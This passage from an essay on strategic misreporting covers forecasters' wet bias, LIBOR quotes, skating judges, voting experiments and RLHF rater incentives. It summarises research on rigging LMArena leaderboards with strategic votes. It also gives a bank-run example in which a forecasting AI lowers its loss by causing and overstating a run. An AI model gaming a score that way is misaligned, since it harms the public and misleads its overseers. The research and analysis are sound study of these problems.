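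She is an outcome-seeker because she would misreport even if her standing as a forecaster could not change, and she would stop if the officer had already decided. Boutilier gives another example from hiring, where a committee member who wants to influence who gets an offer misstates the chance that a candidate will take a job elsewhere. He notes that organisations often can't ignore such advisers, since the people who know most about a decision tend to have a stake in it. He proposes compensating them for what they lose by reporting honestly.

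### The wet bias

Researchers have used the weather forecaster as an example of both seeking credibility and seeking influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the wet bias in a paper about experts who seek credibility, though they attribute it to the public's dislike of surprise rain. Hao and Duan say the forecaster exaggerates to give his forecast more influence on the system's final prediction.

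*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), cited by Roughgarden and Schrijvers, checked about 169,000 of the channel's forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time. Bickel and Kim suggest that software may have been responsible. Forecasters edited the probability indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then adjusted the underlying figures to match. It counted anything up to 29 percent as dry weather and seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly the same.

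In a passage from his book that Econlib reproduces, Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, says the bias in commercial forecasts is probably deliberate and is worst in those aimed most directly at consumers. The blog post *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012) quotes his explanation that people forgive a forecast of rain when the day turns out fine, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Silver also quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, who said that without the bias "we'd probably be in trouble". Rose had also explained the channel's procedures to Bickel and Kim, and the two accounts are compatible, since a company that feared complaints may have had little reason to fix a program that erred toward rain.

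The channel also avoided saying 50 percent, and the evidence of intent is firmer for this habit. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers and reported that the channel did this deliberately, because it believed users would take 50 percent to mean it didn't know. By then, much of the overall wet bias in its next-day forecasts for the warmer months had gone. These forecasts averaged 22.5 percent, and it rained 21.8 percent of the time. In the earlier study, they had averaged 26.2 percent, and it had rained 19.8 percent of the time.

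A forecaster who fears complaints would overstate the chance of rain even if no system could change his weight. He would do so even if every viewer had already decided whether to take an umbrella, because unexpected rain would still annoy them. Viewers' trust could count as a kind of weight, which would make him a weight-seeker whose audience punishes unexpected rain more than unexpected dry weather. Hao and Duan's interpretation is harder to defend, because Bickel and Kim studied forecasts that the channel gave directly to the public, and nothing in their data suggests that the channel was trying to sway a combined prediction.

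### Careless raters and saboteurs

Some raters give answers that don't reflect what they think because they haven't thought about the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels are like this, especially on questions of value, where people may make up an opinion on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so a developer can't count on careless answers to cancel out. A lean in the data is therefore weak evidence that any rater was trying to influence the result.

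Careless and strategic raters can have different effects on a mean. If A picked a number between 0 and 1 at random while B and C were honest, the mean would be about 0.267 on average, a little below the honest 0.3. If A were instead trying to raise the mean, he would report 1 every time, and the mean would be 0.433.

Outcome-seekers and raters who put in too little effort also need different remedies. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) combines bonuses with audits to give human annotators a reason to check an AI's output, which makes sense when the problem is low effort. But an outcome-seeker may already have studied the responses carefully, and paying him to study them harder doesn't change which answer he wants the model to give.

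The saboteur, who wants the system to fail, is harder to tell apart from an outcome-seeker. His payoff depends on the outcome, so he answers both questions as rater A does. He may also send the same report: if he wants the mean to be as far as possible from what B and C want, he reports 1. But their reports can differ when the others' reports change. If B and C reported 0.7 and 0.5, A would report 0.6 to keep the mean where he wants it, while the saboteur would report one end of the scale to spoil the agreement.

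Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work on strategic raters from research on adversarial raters, which typically assumes that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and may flip its labels. A designer can try to make honesty the best policy for A, because the system should take A's honest preference into account. Getting the saboteur to state his preference honestly would achieve little, because he wants a bad model. To protect against him, the designer has to limit how much harm a given share of the labels can do.

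## Evidence on what raters are after

Papers on strategic raters usually assume that someone like rater A skews his reports to move the result, and then examine how the system should respond. The assumption is hard to test on raters because only A knows whether he wants blunter medical answers. Researchers have learned more from settings where outsiders can see or estimate what the reporter stands to gain.

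### Banks and the LIBOR rate

The London interbank offered rate (LIBOR) was a measure of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Each weekday, the banks on a panel stated the rate at which they could borrow. The administrator discarded roughly the highest and lowest quarter of these quotes and averaged the rest. Banks didn't have to show that they had borrowed at the rate they quoted. *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that $300 trillion of financial assets depended on the result.

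A bank could gain from a false quote in two ways. It held loans and derivatives linked to LIBOR, so it might profit from a higher or lower rate. The administrator also published every quote under the bank's name, and a high quote suggested that other banks saw lending to that bank as risky. A bank that wanted to look creditworthy therefore had a reason to quote low.

The first motive, moving the rate, is outcome-seeking. The second, looking sound, concerns reputation but isn't quite weight-seeking, because a bank's standing in the market had no effect on how the formula treated its quote. If the administrator had published a bank's quote but left it out of the average, a bank that wanted to look sound would still have quoted low, while one that only wanted to move the rate would have had no reason to misreport.

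Accounts of what happened inside the banks support both motives. According to a book on the scandal cited by Gandhi and colleagues, the staff who submitted quotes were often instructed to match them to the bank's derivative positions. *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2023) cites a press report on evidence held by the US Department of Justice about a 2010 meeting at Société Générale. An executive there allegedly complained that the bank's quotes were higher than other banks' and told a manager to lower them.

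To measure the two motives, Gandhi and colleagues studied banks' LIBOR quotes in four currencies from 2001 to 2012. They estimated how each bank's share price responded to changes in LIBOR and to changes in the bank's own quote. If a bank's shares tended to rise with LIBOR, the bank probably profited from a higher rate. They then tested whether these estimates predicted the bank's later quotes.

The profit motive did predict them. When a bank's estimated exposure to LIBOR was one standard deviation higher, its average quote over the next month was 0.07 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The dollar panel had about 16 banks, so about eight quotes entered the average, and one bank shifting its quote by 0.07 basis points could move the rate by less than 0.01 basis points. But Deutsche Bank calculated that in September 2008 it could gain or lose up to €68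 million per basis point. At that exposure, even such a small change could be worth about €600,000.

Gandhi and colleagues found evidence of the wish to look creditworthy only when banks were in distress. Bonaldi, who studied dollar quotes from September 2007 to December 2010, concludes that this wish was the main cause of misreporting. He estimates that honest quotes would have raised LIBOR by at least 25 basis points, on average, in the aftermath of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy. This figure measures the error in the whole rate, so it isn't comparable to the 0.07, which measures a difference between banks with larger and smaller stakes.

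Bonaldi used only the quotes. He assumed that, over many days, all the banks on the panel had the same average borrowing cost, and that the mean of each bank's daily costs equaled the median. He could then attribute persistent differences between banks' quotes, and any skew in them, to misreporting. Equal average costs are a strong assumption for a banking crisis, but the wish to look creditworthy remained the main motive in a version of the model that dropped this assumption.

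Both studies find that banks quoted low rates during the crisis to look sound. For the quieter years before it, Gandhi and colleagues find that banks adjusted their quotes for profit, while Bonaldi finds no manipulation. By Bonaldi's estimates, a model in which banks sought only to influence the outcome would miss most of the misreporting in 2008.

Enforcement also mattered. Gandhi and colleagues find no link between banks' exposure to LIBOR and their quotes after 2010, when investigations intensified, even among banks that regulators never punished. LIBOR was calculated the same way until 2013, and the banks presumably still preferred a profitable rate, so fear of penalties probably stopped them from manipulating it. The five most heavily penalised banks had gained an estimated $4.15 billion in market value from their own manipulation, less than they paid in fines.

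### Figure-skating judges

Judges at international skating competitions come from the same countries as some of the skaters, which makes their likely favourites easy to identify. Before 2002, each judge ranked the skaters, and the skater with the best median rank won. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, reports that judges in this period placed skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did, where the standard deviation measures how much judges typically differed over the same performance.

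Foreign judges also gave a skater higher marks when one of his compatriots was on the panel. Each foreign judge raised the marks by only about a third as much as the compatriot did, but there were seven or eight foreign judges, and together they accounted for 70 to 75 percent of the skater's total gain.

Zitzewitz suggests that judges may have traded votes. A skater whom five of nine judges ranked first would win even if the other four ranked him last, so a biased judge usually needed other judges' votes to decide a result. At the 2002 Olympics, a French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to support a Russian pair in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later withdrew the statement. In data from after the scandal, Zitzewitz found that skaters did slightly better when compatriots were judging other disciplines at the same event, as one would expect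 if judges traded votes across disciplines.

Under the scoring system introduced after the scandal, Zitzewitz found that skaters with a compatriot on the judging panel had an advantage only in the subjective marks. They had none in the points for a programme's difficulty or in deductions for falls, where judges have little discretion. If skaters simply performed better when a compatriot was judging, they should have done better on those measures too.

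Even so, a judge who gives compatriots higher marks may honestly prefer the style of skating she grew up with, rather than be trying to fix the result. According to BuzzFeed News, judges may not know that they favour their compatriots. *Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) likewise connects the bias to how judges and athletes are socialised in their own countries. In these cases, the judge reports what she thinks, so no rule that rewards honesty would remove the bias.

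Judges also want to be chosen again. Zitzewitz's earlier work found that national skating federations tended to pick the judges with the strongest records of national bias. In ski jumping, the international federation chose the judges and picked the least biased. Quoted in Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014), Zitzewitz says that skating judges may be more biased than they would like to be because their federations pressure them. Such a judge is closer to a weight-seeker, because she wants a place on future panels. Her federation, which controls that place, is the outcome-seeker. If she had a guaranteed seat for life, she might mark more fairly, but her federation would still want its skaters to win.

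A rater who wants to influence the outcome should favour compatriots more when more is at stake, but the evidence is mixed. The passage in Mother Jones describes skating judges as more biased in lesser contests. In Zitzewitz's data from 2003 to 2009, having a compatriot on the panel was a bigger advantage at major championships than at junior events.

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark, partly so that judges could secretly break their deals. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20 percent, though the increase was not statistically significant. Panels had also grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted each judge's influence. The union then replaced the median rank with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme marks. The advantage rose slightly again,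 but the union changed much else about scoring at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trimmed mean.

### Experiments on the mean and the median

In a laboratory, researchers know each participant's ideal point because they assign it, and they pay participants more when the result is closer to their ideal points. Because this payment gives every participant a reason to steer the result, such experiments can't show whether real raters want to do so, but they can show whether people with that aim discover exaggeration and use it.

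In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) put 120 people, mostly students, in groups of five. Each group divided 100 units of money among three projects over several rounds. Some groups used the mean of the members' proposals, while others used a "normalised median", which is the median proposal for each project, scaled so that the three add up to 100.

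When the mean of the votes set the outcome, only 6 percent of votes exactly matched the voter's ideal division. People who knew only their own ideal point quickly learned not to vote honestly, and the share of honest votes fell from 21 percent in the first round to 2 percent in the fifth. They saw each round's result but not each other's votes, and could work out from the result which way to shift their own. From the second round on, 47 percent of votes were the best reply to the rest of the group's votes in the previous round.

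Under the normalised median, 19 percent of votes were honest. This was three times the share under the mean, but low for a rule that usually made honesty a good strategy. About 60 percent of votes were a best reply if everyone else was honest. Many participants could not change the result alone, so they earned the same amount whether they voted honestly or falsely, and they often voted falsely. Some said they had tried to "irritate the others". A researcher who counted false votes in this experiment would greatly overestimate how many people were improving their own outcome.

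Participants missed one profitable lie under the normalised median. In one set-up, a participant's ideal division was 20, 20 and 60, and honest votes from all five members would have produced 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If he alone had proposed 35, 35 and 30, the medians would have been 10, 10 and 30, which give his ideal division when scaled up to total 100. People readily exaggerated in the obvious direction, but no one in this position found the lie that required understating the project they cared about most, even when shown everyone's ideal points.

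The average payoff was about 18 percent higher under the normalised median than under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann chose ideal points for which the most natural equilibrium gave the same division of money under both rules, and they attribute the difference to how people actually voted. Other ideal points might give a different result.

*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) shows in theory and by experiment that people keep exaggerating when extreme reports are trimmed, unless the trimming is very heavy. LIBOR and the new skating system both used trimmed means, so their designers could not count on the trimming to make reports honest.

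People manipulate much less often when it is risky. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2008) had committees of three choose among options a, b, c and d by Borda count, with each voter giving the options 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. They told one member of each committee what the other two wanted. This member preferred a, then b, c and d. If everyone voted honestly, b would win with 10 points to 9 for a and 8 for c. If he instead gave b 1 point and d 3, a would win with 9 points to 8 each for b and c.

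Only 11 to 17 percent of the informed members manipulated the vote in this way when they knew the others' preferences but not their actual votes. The lead was so narrow that an unexpected vote could make c win, and c paid much less than b. Almost half of the informed members instead gave extra support to b, their second choice, apparently to protect themselves from a worse result. When the researchers also showed them the other two votes, which removed the risk, 50 to 52 percent of those who could gain from manipulation did so.

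### Votes on model leaderboards

On the website LMArena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. As in reward modelling, this works much like a Borda count, so a voter can help one model by voting in contests between others.

Suppose voters compare models X, Y and Z in each possible pair 100 times. Y beats X by 52 votes to 48, and both beat Z by 70 to 30. Because every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the total number of wins. Now five people who honestly prefer Y to Z vote for Z instead:

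| Model | Wins with honest votes | Wins after five false votes |
|---|---|---|
| X | 118 | 118 |
| Y | 122 | 117 |
| Z | 60 | 65 |

X moves into first place, although nobody changed a vote in a contest that included X.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated strategic voting on about 100,000 public LMArena comparisons of 55 models. They chose a model to promote and added as many as 10,000 strategic votes. In one version, a program calculated which vote in each contest would help the chosen model most. This lifted models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten.

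The other version used a simpler rule, which was to vote for the chosen model whenever it appeared and otherwise for the weaker of the two. This raised models by up to 15 places and brought 15 of them into the top five, compared with eight under the more elaborate method. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or under 2 percent of the total, were often enough to raise a model two or three places.

A voter who can choose the prompts may be able to steer a ranking while voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues added comparisons only in the language where a model did best, copying the results from real votes. Extra prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 added comparisons could shift ranks.

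The simulations show that the rankings are vulnerable, but not how often anyone votes this way. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move the live rankings, for ethical reasons. Their main results also assume that the voter knows which models he is comparing. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a rise that takes 2,000 votes in the smaller set might take about 100,000 on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes.

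The motive for manipulating a leaderboard is easier to establish than the manipulation itself. A high rank can bring a developer customers and investment, so a developer that organised false votes would clearly be seeking an outcome. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documents strategic voting in Kiribati, where some elections use the Borda count. This makes strategic voting on leaderboards plausible, but an ordinary LMArena user comparing two chatbots out of curiosity has much less at stake than a voter choosing a government.

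### Paid annotators and interested users

The case that people who label data for RLHF behave strategically often relies on evidence from other kinds of work. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* cites weather forecasters' wet bias, which is poor evidence that they want to sway a combined forecast. It also cites workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Many of them give false answers to screening questions, for example about their age group or past experience, to qualify for better-paid tasks.

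This shows that some online workers lie about themselves to get paid work. A worker who pretends to own a certain phone so that he can enter a study may not care what the study finds. He would tell the same lie if the researchers planned to throw away the results, and he would stop if his answer didn't affect which tasks he could do.

A paid annotator may care most about keeping his job, and this can lead him to choose the opposite label from the one he would choose to influence the model. Suppose he prefers the blunter of two answers but expects 70 percent of his colleagues to choose the gentler one, and his employer drops annotators who disagree with the others too often. He has a 70 percent chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague if he picks the gentle answer, and a 30 percent chance if he picks the blunt one. The gentle answer is therefore safer for his job, but choosing it moves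 the model away from the bluntness he prefers.

A rater in the same position who wanted to influence the outcome would choose the blunt answer, and would do so more consistently than their real preference justifies. Because exaggeration pushes the labels of raters who disagree further apart and agreement checks draw them together, a developer that finds suspiciously uniform labels may have a problem that a defence against exaggeration would not fix. Coyne objects to agreement checks because raters with authority have no common answer to converge on. That objection becomes more serious if raters also learn from the checks to hide their views.

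A developer could test directly whether annotators are trying to influence the model. It could give two groups the same comparisons, pay and quality checks, but tell one group that its labels will train the next model and the other that its labels are only for practice. If annotators want to steer the model, the first group should give more one-sided labels. If they care only about pay or continued work, the two groups should give similar labels.

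Without such evidence, it is only an assumption that paid annotators seek to influence outcomes. Some surely have strong opinions about how a chatbot should behave, but an annotator usually supplies a small part of the data and may never see how his labels affected the finished model. A LIBOR bank, by contrast, was one of about 16 on its panel, saw the new rate every day and knew whether it would profit from a higher or lower rate.

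Volunteers and ordinary users have no job to protect, so agreement checks put less pressure on them. They can therefore act more easily on a preference about the outcome, but they may not have one. Someone who clicks thumbs-down may only be annoyed by a bad answer, and a single click among millions is unlikely to change the model. Here too, outcome-seeking is an assumption about the typical person. It is more plausible for users with a particular interest and a way to multiply their influence, such as a company that asks its staff to vote for its own model or a campaign group whose members all submit the same feedback.

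Navigation apps also collect reports from users with interests of their own. A resident who wants less traffic on his street could report a nonexistent jam so that the app sends drivers elsewhere. In California, nearly 40,000 sensors in the road surface record whether traffic was slow, so a platform with access to the data could later identify his report as false and give his reports less weight.

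## Why truthfulness for weight does not carry over to outcomes

Lowering the resident's weight afterwards may not deter him, because his false report can send drivers elsewhere before the sensor data reach the platform. Suppose he believes that a jam is 5 percent likely and reports it as certain. Under the multiplicative rule with quadratic loss and a step size of 0.1, he loses about 9 percent of his expected weight. If the platform averages his errors over 20 questions and he answers the other 19 honestly, he loses less than half a percent. An expert who wants only weight would avoid even that loss, but the resident may accept it to keep his street quiet.

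The guarantee that honesty maximises weight rests on four premises: the system observes a result, the reports do not affect that result, each report states a belief about a fact, and the expert cares only about his weight. At least the last premise fails for the resident, and all four can fail for Rater A, who wants medical answers with fewer caveats.

### Weight as a stand-in for influence

Hao and Duan start with a rater much like A, who misreports to pull the aggregate toward his own preference, but they define his payoff as the sum of his weights over all *T* rounds, which does not include the aggregate.

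In each round of Hao and Duan's mechanism, a rater reports on a batch of response pairs. The system compares his reports with customers' later choices and uses the mean squared error as his loss in the multiplicative rule. Quadratic loss is proper, so honest reports maximise his expected weight in the next round. Because the rule multiplies weights, a loss in one round also lowers every later weight, so a rater who wants the largest total weight is honest throughout. The proof holds for the payoff they chose, but it does not show where the aggregate ends up.

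They set the step size for *N* raters at (2/3)√(2 ln *N*/*T*) and prove that

regret ≤ 3√(*T* ln *N*/2).

With three raters and 100 rounds, the step size is about 0.099, and the bound on regret against the best rater's true preferences is about 22, or 0.22 a round. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.022 a round. The proof assumes that raters report honestly, so the bound depends on the truthfulness result.

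Hao and Duan tested the mechanism on a task in which a model summarises Reddit posts. With five simulated raters, 100 rounds and 50 pairs a round, the more accurate raters ended up with more weight. With 100 raters, regret per round shrank under the mechanism but not under an equal-weight mean or a median. Because a computer generated both the raters' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random, the simulations could show that the mechanism can identify accurate reports, but not that people would report honestly.

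Even a rater who seeks influence only through weight can sometimes gain by misreporting, because his influence on the aggregate depends on his share of the total weight. Hao and Duan use the same update and loss as Freeman and colleagues' counterexample, so their raters are honest if they care about their running total, but not always if they care about their share. Freeman and colleagues' own rule removes this small distortion.

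### What A pays for exaggerating

Neither rule restrains A much. This example follows Hao and Duan in assuming that his ideal point of 0.6 is also the probability he gives to customers preferring the answer without caveats. B and C report honestly, and the step size is 0.1.

| A's report | Mean this round | A's expected loss | A's expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.24 | 0.976 |
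| 1 | 0.433 | 0.40 | 0.960 |

By exaggerating, A moves the mean 0.133 closer to what he wants and loses about 1.6 percent of his expected weight. If everyone were honest in the next round, that loss would lower the expected mean by less than 0.002. Exaggerating reduces his expected share by nearly as much under Freeman and colleagues' rule (0.36 percentage points) as under the standard rule (0.38).

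The designer could make A lose more weight for exaggerating by using a larger step size. At one half, the largest usual value, A would lose about 9 percent of his expected weight. But a system designed for low regret over many rounds needs small steps, or a few unlucky results will take away much of a good forecaster's weight. For three raters over 10,000 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives a step size of about 0.01. A single exaggeration then reduces A's expected weight by 0.16 percent and still moves the mean by 0.133, although the loss lasts for more rounds.

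Smaller lies lose A less weight relative to how far they move the mean. If he raises his report by an amount *d*, the mean moves by *d*/3, while his expected weight falls by *d*² times the step size. At a step size of 0.1, reporting 0.61 instead of 0.6 moves the mean by 0.0033 and loses him about a thousandth of a percent of his weight. So whatever the step size, anyone who cares about the mean at all benefits from some exaggeration. Suppose A values his whole weight ten times as much as moving the mean from 0 to 1. At a step size of 0.1, his best report is still about 0.77.

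He can also choose where to lie. Because the system averages errors over a batch, exaggerating on one pair out of 50 lowers A's weight by about 0.03 percent, but the exaggeration still has its full effect on that pair. A rater with a strong opinion on one subject can exaggerate there, answer everything else carefully, and keep an excellent record.

Hao and Duan's payoff suits raters who want continued work or standing, as many paid annotators may. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, their extension of the model, notes that honesty remains optimal for any payoff that rises with expected total weight, so the result covers a wide range of such raters. An outcome-seeker may also protect his weight so that he can sway later decisions. That is a reason to exaggerate less, but not to report exactly 0.6.

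Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their model from Hao and Duan's partly because they study a single, fixed collection of labels, so the system has no later round in which to reduce a dishonest rater's weight. They also don't assume that the system takes a weighted average, and their raters care about how the trained model behaves. They describe Hao and Duan's raters as seeking to influence only the estimated reward. This description fits the motive in Hao and Duan's introduction better than the payoff in their formula, which includes neither the estimated reward nor the trained model's behaviour.

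### Scoring a preference against customers' choices

Hao and Duan can score A because they treat his preference as a forecast of what customers will choose, but his preference and his forecast can differ. Suppose A favours the answer without caveats at 0.6 but expects only 30 percent of customers to agree. His expected quadratic loss is 0.30 if he reports his preference and 0.21 if he reports 0.3, so the rule that makes forecasters honest would penalise him for stating his own view. If he wants weight, he reports 0.3, and the system receives his forecast of customers' choices but no information about his own preference.

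A company that aims to please customers may be content with that. Customers' preferences then decide which answer is right, and raters' forecasts are useful only because they help the company guess those preferences before the release. This makes less sense for medical caveats, where a company might consult raters precisely because customers could prefer an answer that is bad for them.

An honest preference can also depend on a belief about the system's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people who compare unfinished attempts at a task. A rater's preference depends partly on what he expects the system to do next. He may favour a bold start from a capable system and reject the same start from a less capable one. In the paper's human study, priming changed participants' preferences, which suggests that beliefs about the system's abilities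 affected their labels. Such beliefs can be wrong, and a developer might improve the labels by telling raters what the system can do. But A and B could agree about the system's abilities and still want different numbers of caveats.

Some systems have no observed result, so they infer one from the reports. A common method, expectation–maximisation, estimates the right answers, rates each worker by how well he matches those estimates, and uses the ratings to improve the estimates. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper proves that this method doesn't make honesty optimal even for a worker who wants only weight. If everyone else says yes, he looks more reliable by saying yes too, whatever he believes. A rater with an unusual taste would have the same reason to hide it.

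Economists who design payments for subjective answers offer a better reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions two such methods, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, for eliciting honest answers when no one can observe the truth. Peer prediction uses each rater's answer to predict another's. For example, suppose people who prefer blunt answers expect 30 percent of their colleagues to prefer them too, while people who prefer gentle answers expect only 20 percent to prefer blunt ones. The system has both figures. If A labels the blunt answer as better, the system enters a forecast of 0.3 that a random colleague will choose the blunt answer. If he labels the gentle one as better, it enters 0.2.

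A prefers the blunt answer, so his probability is 0.3. His expected loss is 0.21 if he is honest and 0.22 if he lies. Provided that his colleague is honest, A therefore maximises his payment by revealing a taste he knows most people don't share. A simple check on agreement would have favoured the gentle answer. Peer prediction thus largely answers the objection that nobody can score a preference.

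Paying for accuracy encourages honesty only in raters who want the payment. An outcome-seeker compares the payment with the effect a false label would have on the model. In this example, lying raises his expected loss by only 0.01, so the designer would have to pay a great deal for each unit of accuracy to deter a rater with strong views from lying. The designer would also need reliable figures for what each kind of rater expects of the others.

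### Questions with an answer that someone can check

In 2026, Hao and Duan moved from questions of taste to questions of fact. In their setting, workers help a platform judge such things as whether a route was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m. or whether a radio channel was idle. The platform later learns the answer from road sensors or transmission records. A report of 0.6 is now an ordinary probability, so the platform can ask for a worker's belief and compare it with the result.

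The 2026 paper keeps the earlier update rule and regret bound, and shows that both tolerate some faulty checks. If the recorded answer is wrong with a small probability ε, independently of what the workers report, a weight-seeker's best report lies within ε of his belief, and regret per round rises by at most 2ε. For instance, if one record in ten is wrong, a worker whose belief is 0.6 should report 0.58. This result assumes that a correct answer exists and is sometimes misrecorded, so it does not cover A's wish for fewer caveats, which has no correct answer.

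Hao and Duan also ran an experiment with GPT-2, a small, old language model, which they trained to classify a radio channel as busy or not. They used a dataset of about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions and ran 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 tests. Their rule gave the best results, followed by the median. The workers' beliefs came from radio measurements, so the experiment did not involve anyone's taste.

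Workers on the new tasks may still have an interest in the answer. The paper says that they seek "influence or payment" and again measures both by total weight. But a device that wants a channel to itself could report it as busy to keep others away, much as the resident invents a traffic jam. The platform would eventually discover the lie and reduce the device's weight, but only after the device had used the channel.

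### Reports that change the result

The accuracy guarantee also assumes that a report can't change the result it is later scored against. This may not hold in RLHF, because the raters' reports train the model whose answers customers then judge. If customers come to like the style they see most, A's exaggeration moves their preferences toward his report. Suppose their probability of preferring the answer without caveats rises by half as much as the mean report. A's report of 1 then raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.667, and exaggerating reduces his expected weight by just under 1 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

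Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study experts who want only a good score but whose forecasts influence events. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the expert's belief about the event after he makes it, and use this as their standard of honesty. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The formula for their reaction gives fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent.

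Under quadratic loss, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent and 0.24 at 60 percent, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster can lower its expected loss to 0.054 by dishonestly announcing that a run is certain, because the formula then makes a run 94.6 percent likely. A proper score thus rewards the forecaster for causing a run and overstating its probability.

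Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases in which the best report is not a fixed point, even when only one fixed point exists. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors greater than 5 to 10 percent were common. They also bound the gap between the best report and the event's actual probability:

gap ≤ influence × slope / curvature.

Influence measures how strongly the forecast affects the event. Slope measures how much the expert gains when the event becomes more predictable, and curvature measures how sharply the score punishes inaccuracy. For events with two possible results and limited influence, a designer can choose a score that makes the forecast's inaccuracy as small as he likes. No score can achieve this for events with three or more possible results. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that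 strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that deters it. His model includes audits, such as a subpoena for the documents behind a financial institution's published figure.

These repairs give less protection against an expert who cares about the events themselves than against one who manipulates events to improve his score. In the bank example, a speculator who would profit from a run could forecast 90 percent, and a shareholder in the bank could forecast 10 percent. Both forecasts would be honest by the fixed-point standard and have the same expected quadratic loss. Judging by accuracy alone, the newspaper would have no reason to prefer the shareholder's forecast, even though it would probably save the bank and the speculator's would probably ruin it.

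### The best rater as a benchmark

The regret bound compares the system with the single best rater in hindsight. In *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*, Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia (2017) apply the same benchmark to elections and propose giving more weight to voters who supported good choices in the past. They say the idea is most applicable to "repeated aggregation of objective opinions". Their example is a group of engineers who choose which prototype to develop and can later see how well it sold. An engineer who keeps backing successful prototypes probably knows something her colleagues don't, so the company should give her vote more weight.

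Any voting rule can provably be paired with a weighting scheme whose regret per round shrinks toward zero, if the scheme may set the weights partly at random. This holds even if the company sees only how the chosen prototype sold, and not how the others would have sold. But someone still has to measure success in a way that everyone accepts.

The benchmark gives a strange result in the medical example. Suppose the three raters always report 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and customers prefer the answer without caveats 60 percent of the time. With a step size of 0.1 and one comparison a round, A would typically hold about 80 percent of the weight after 100 rounds and over 99 percent after 300. The aggregate would settle near 0.6. This would be a success if the raters were forecasting customers' choices, since only A's forecasts would have been accurate.

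If A, B and C were reporting what they wanted, the system would have replaced a compromise with A's preference. The mean of their honest reports, 0.3, is a total of 0.6 away from their three ideal points, while an aggregate of 0.6 is a total of 0.9 away. A would no longer need to exaggerate, because his report would be the aggregate, but the system would have obtained his honesty by ignoring B and C. Hao and Duan (2026) describe their aim as finding the best worker and discarding inaccurate ones "with vanishing weights". That is reasonable for people who misjudge traffic, but B and C would not be misjudging anything by saying what they want.

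Unequal weights can be defensible even on questions of value. If B is a doctor whose caution reflects what she has seen happen to patients, a company could have good reason to listen to her more. It should then score her on what happens to patients, which is a matter of fact, and not on whether customers share her taste in answers. Where the disagreement really is about values, Halpern and colleagues argue that the task is to find fair principles for combining them. Kleine Buening and colleagues accordingly judge a trained model by the raters' average payoff, assuming that the raters represent the wider population.

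The choice of benchmark also affects how one reads Hao and Duan's criticism of simpler methods. They prove that the regret of the equal-weight mean grows in proportion to the number of rounds, using a case where one rater is right every time and the others pull the mean far from the result. An engineering firm should worry about that case, but it doesn't count against giving A, B and C an equal say over caveats, since none of them can be right every time about what all three want.

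### The median under two payoffs

Whether the median is truthful depends on what raters are assumed to want. Economists often recommend it as a way to get honest reports, but Hao and Duan (2024) conclude that it is untruthful. They assume that a rater gets weight only if the system selects his report. If raters A, B and C honestly report 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the system selects B's report. A and C get no weight, so each would do better by copying B.

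The raters can also all settle on 0.9 instead of 0.2, although 0.9 is nobody's true preference. If B and C both report 0.9, the median is 0.9 whatever A reports, and A has a chance of selection only if he reports 0.9 too. Hao and Duan prove that any common number can be an equilibrium in this way.

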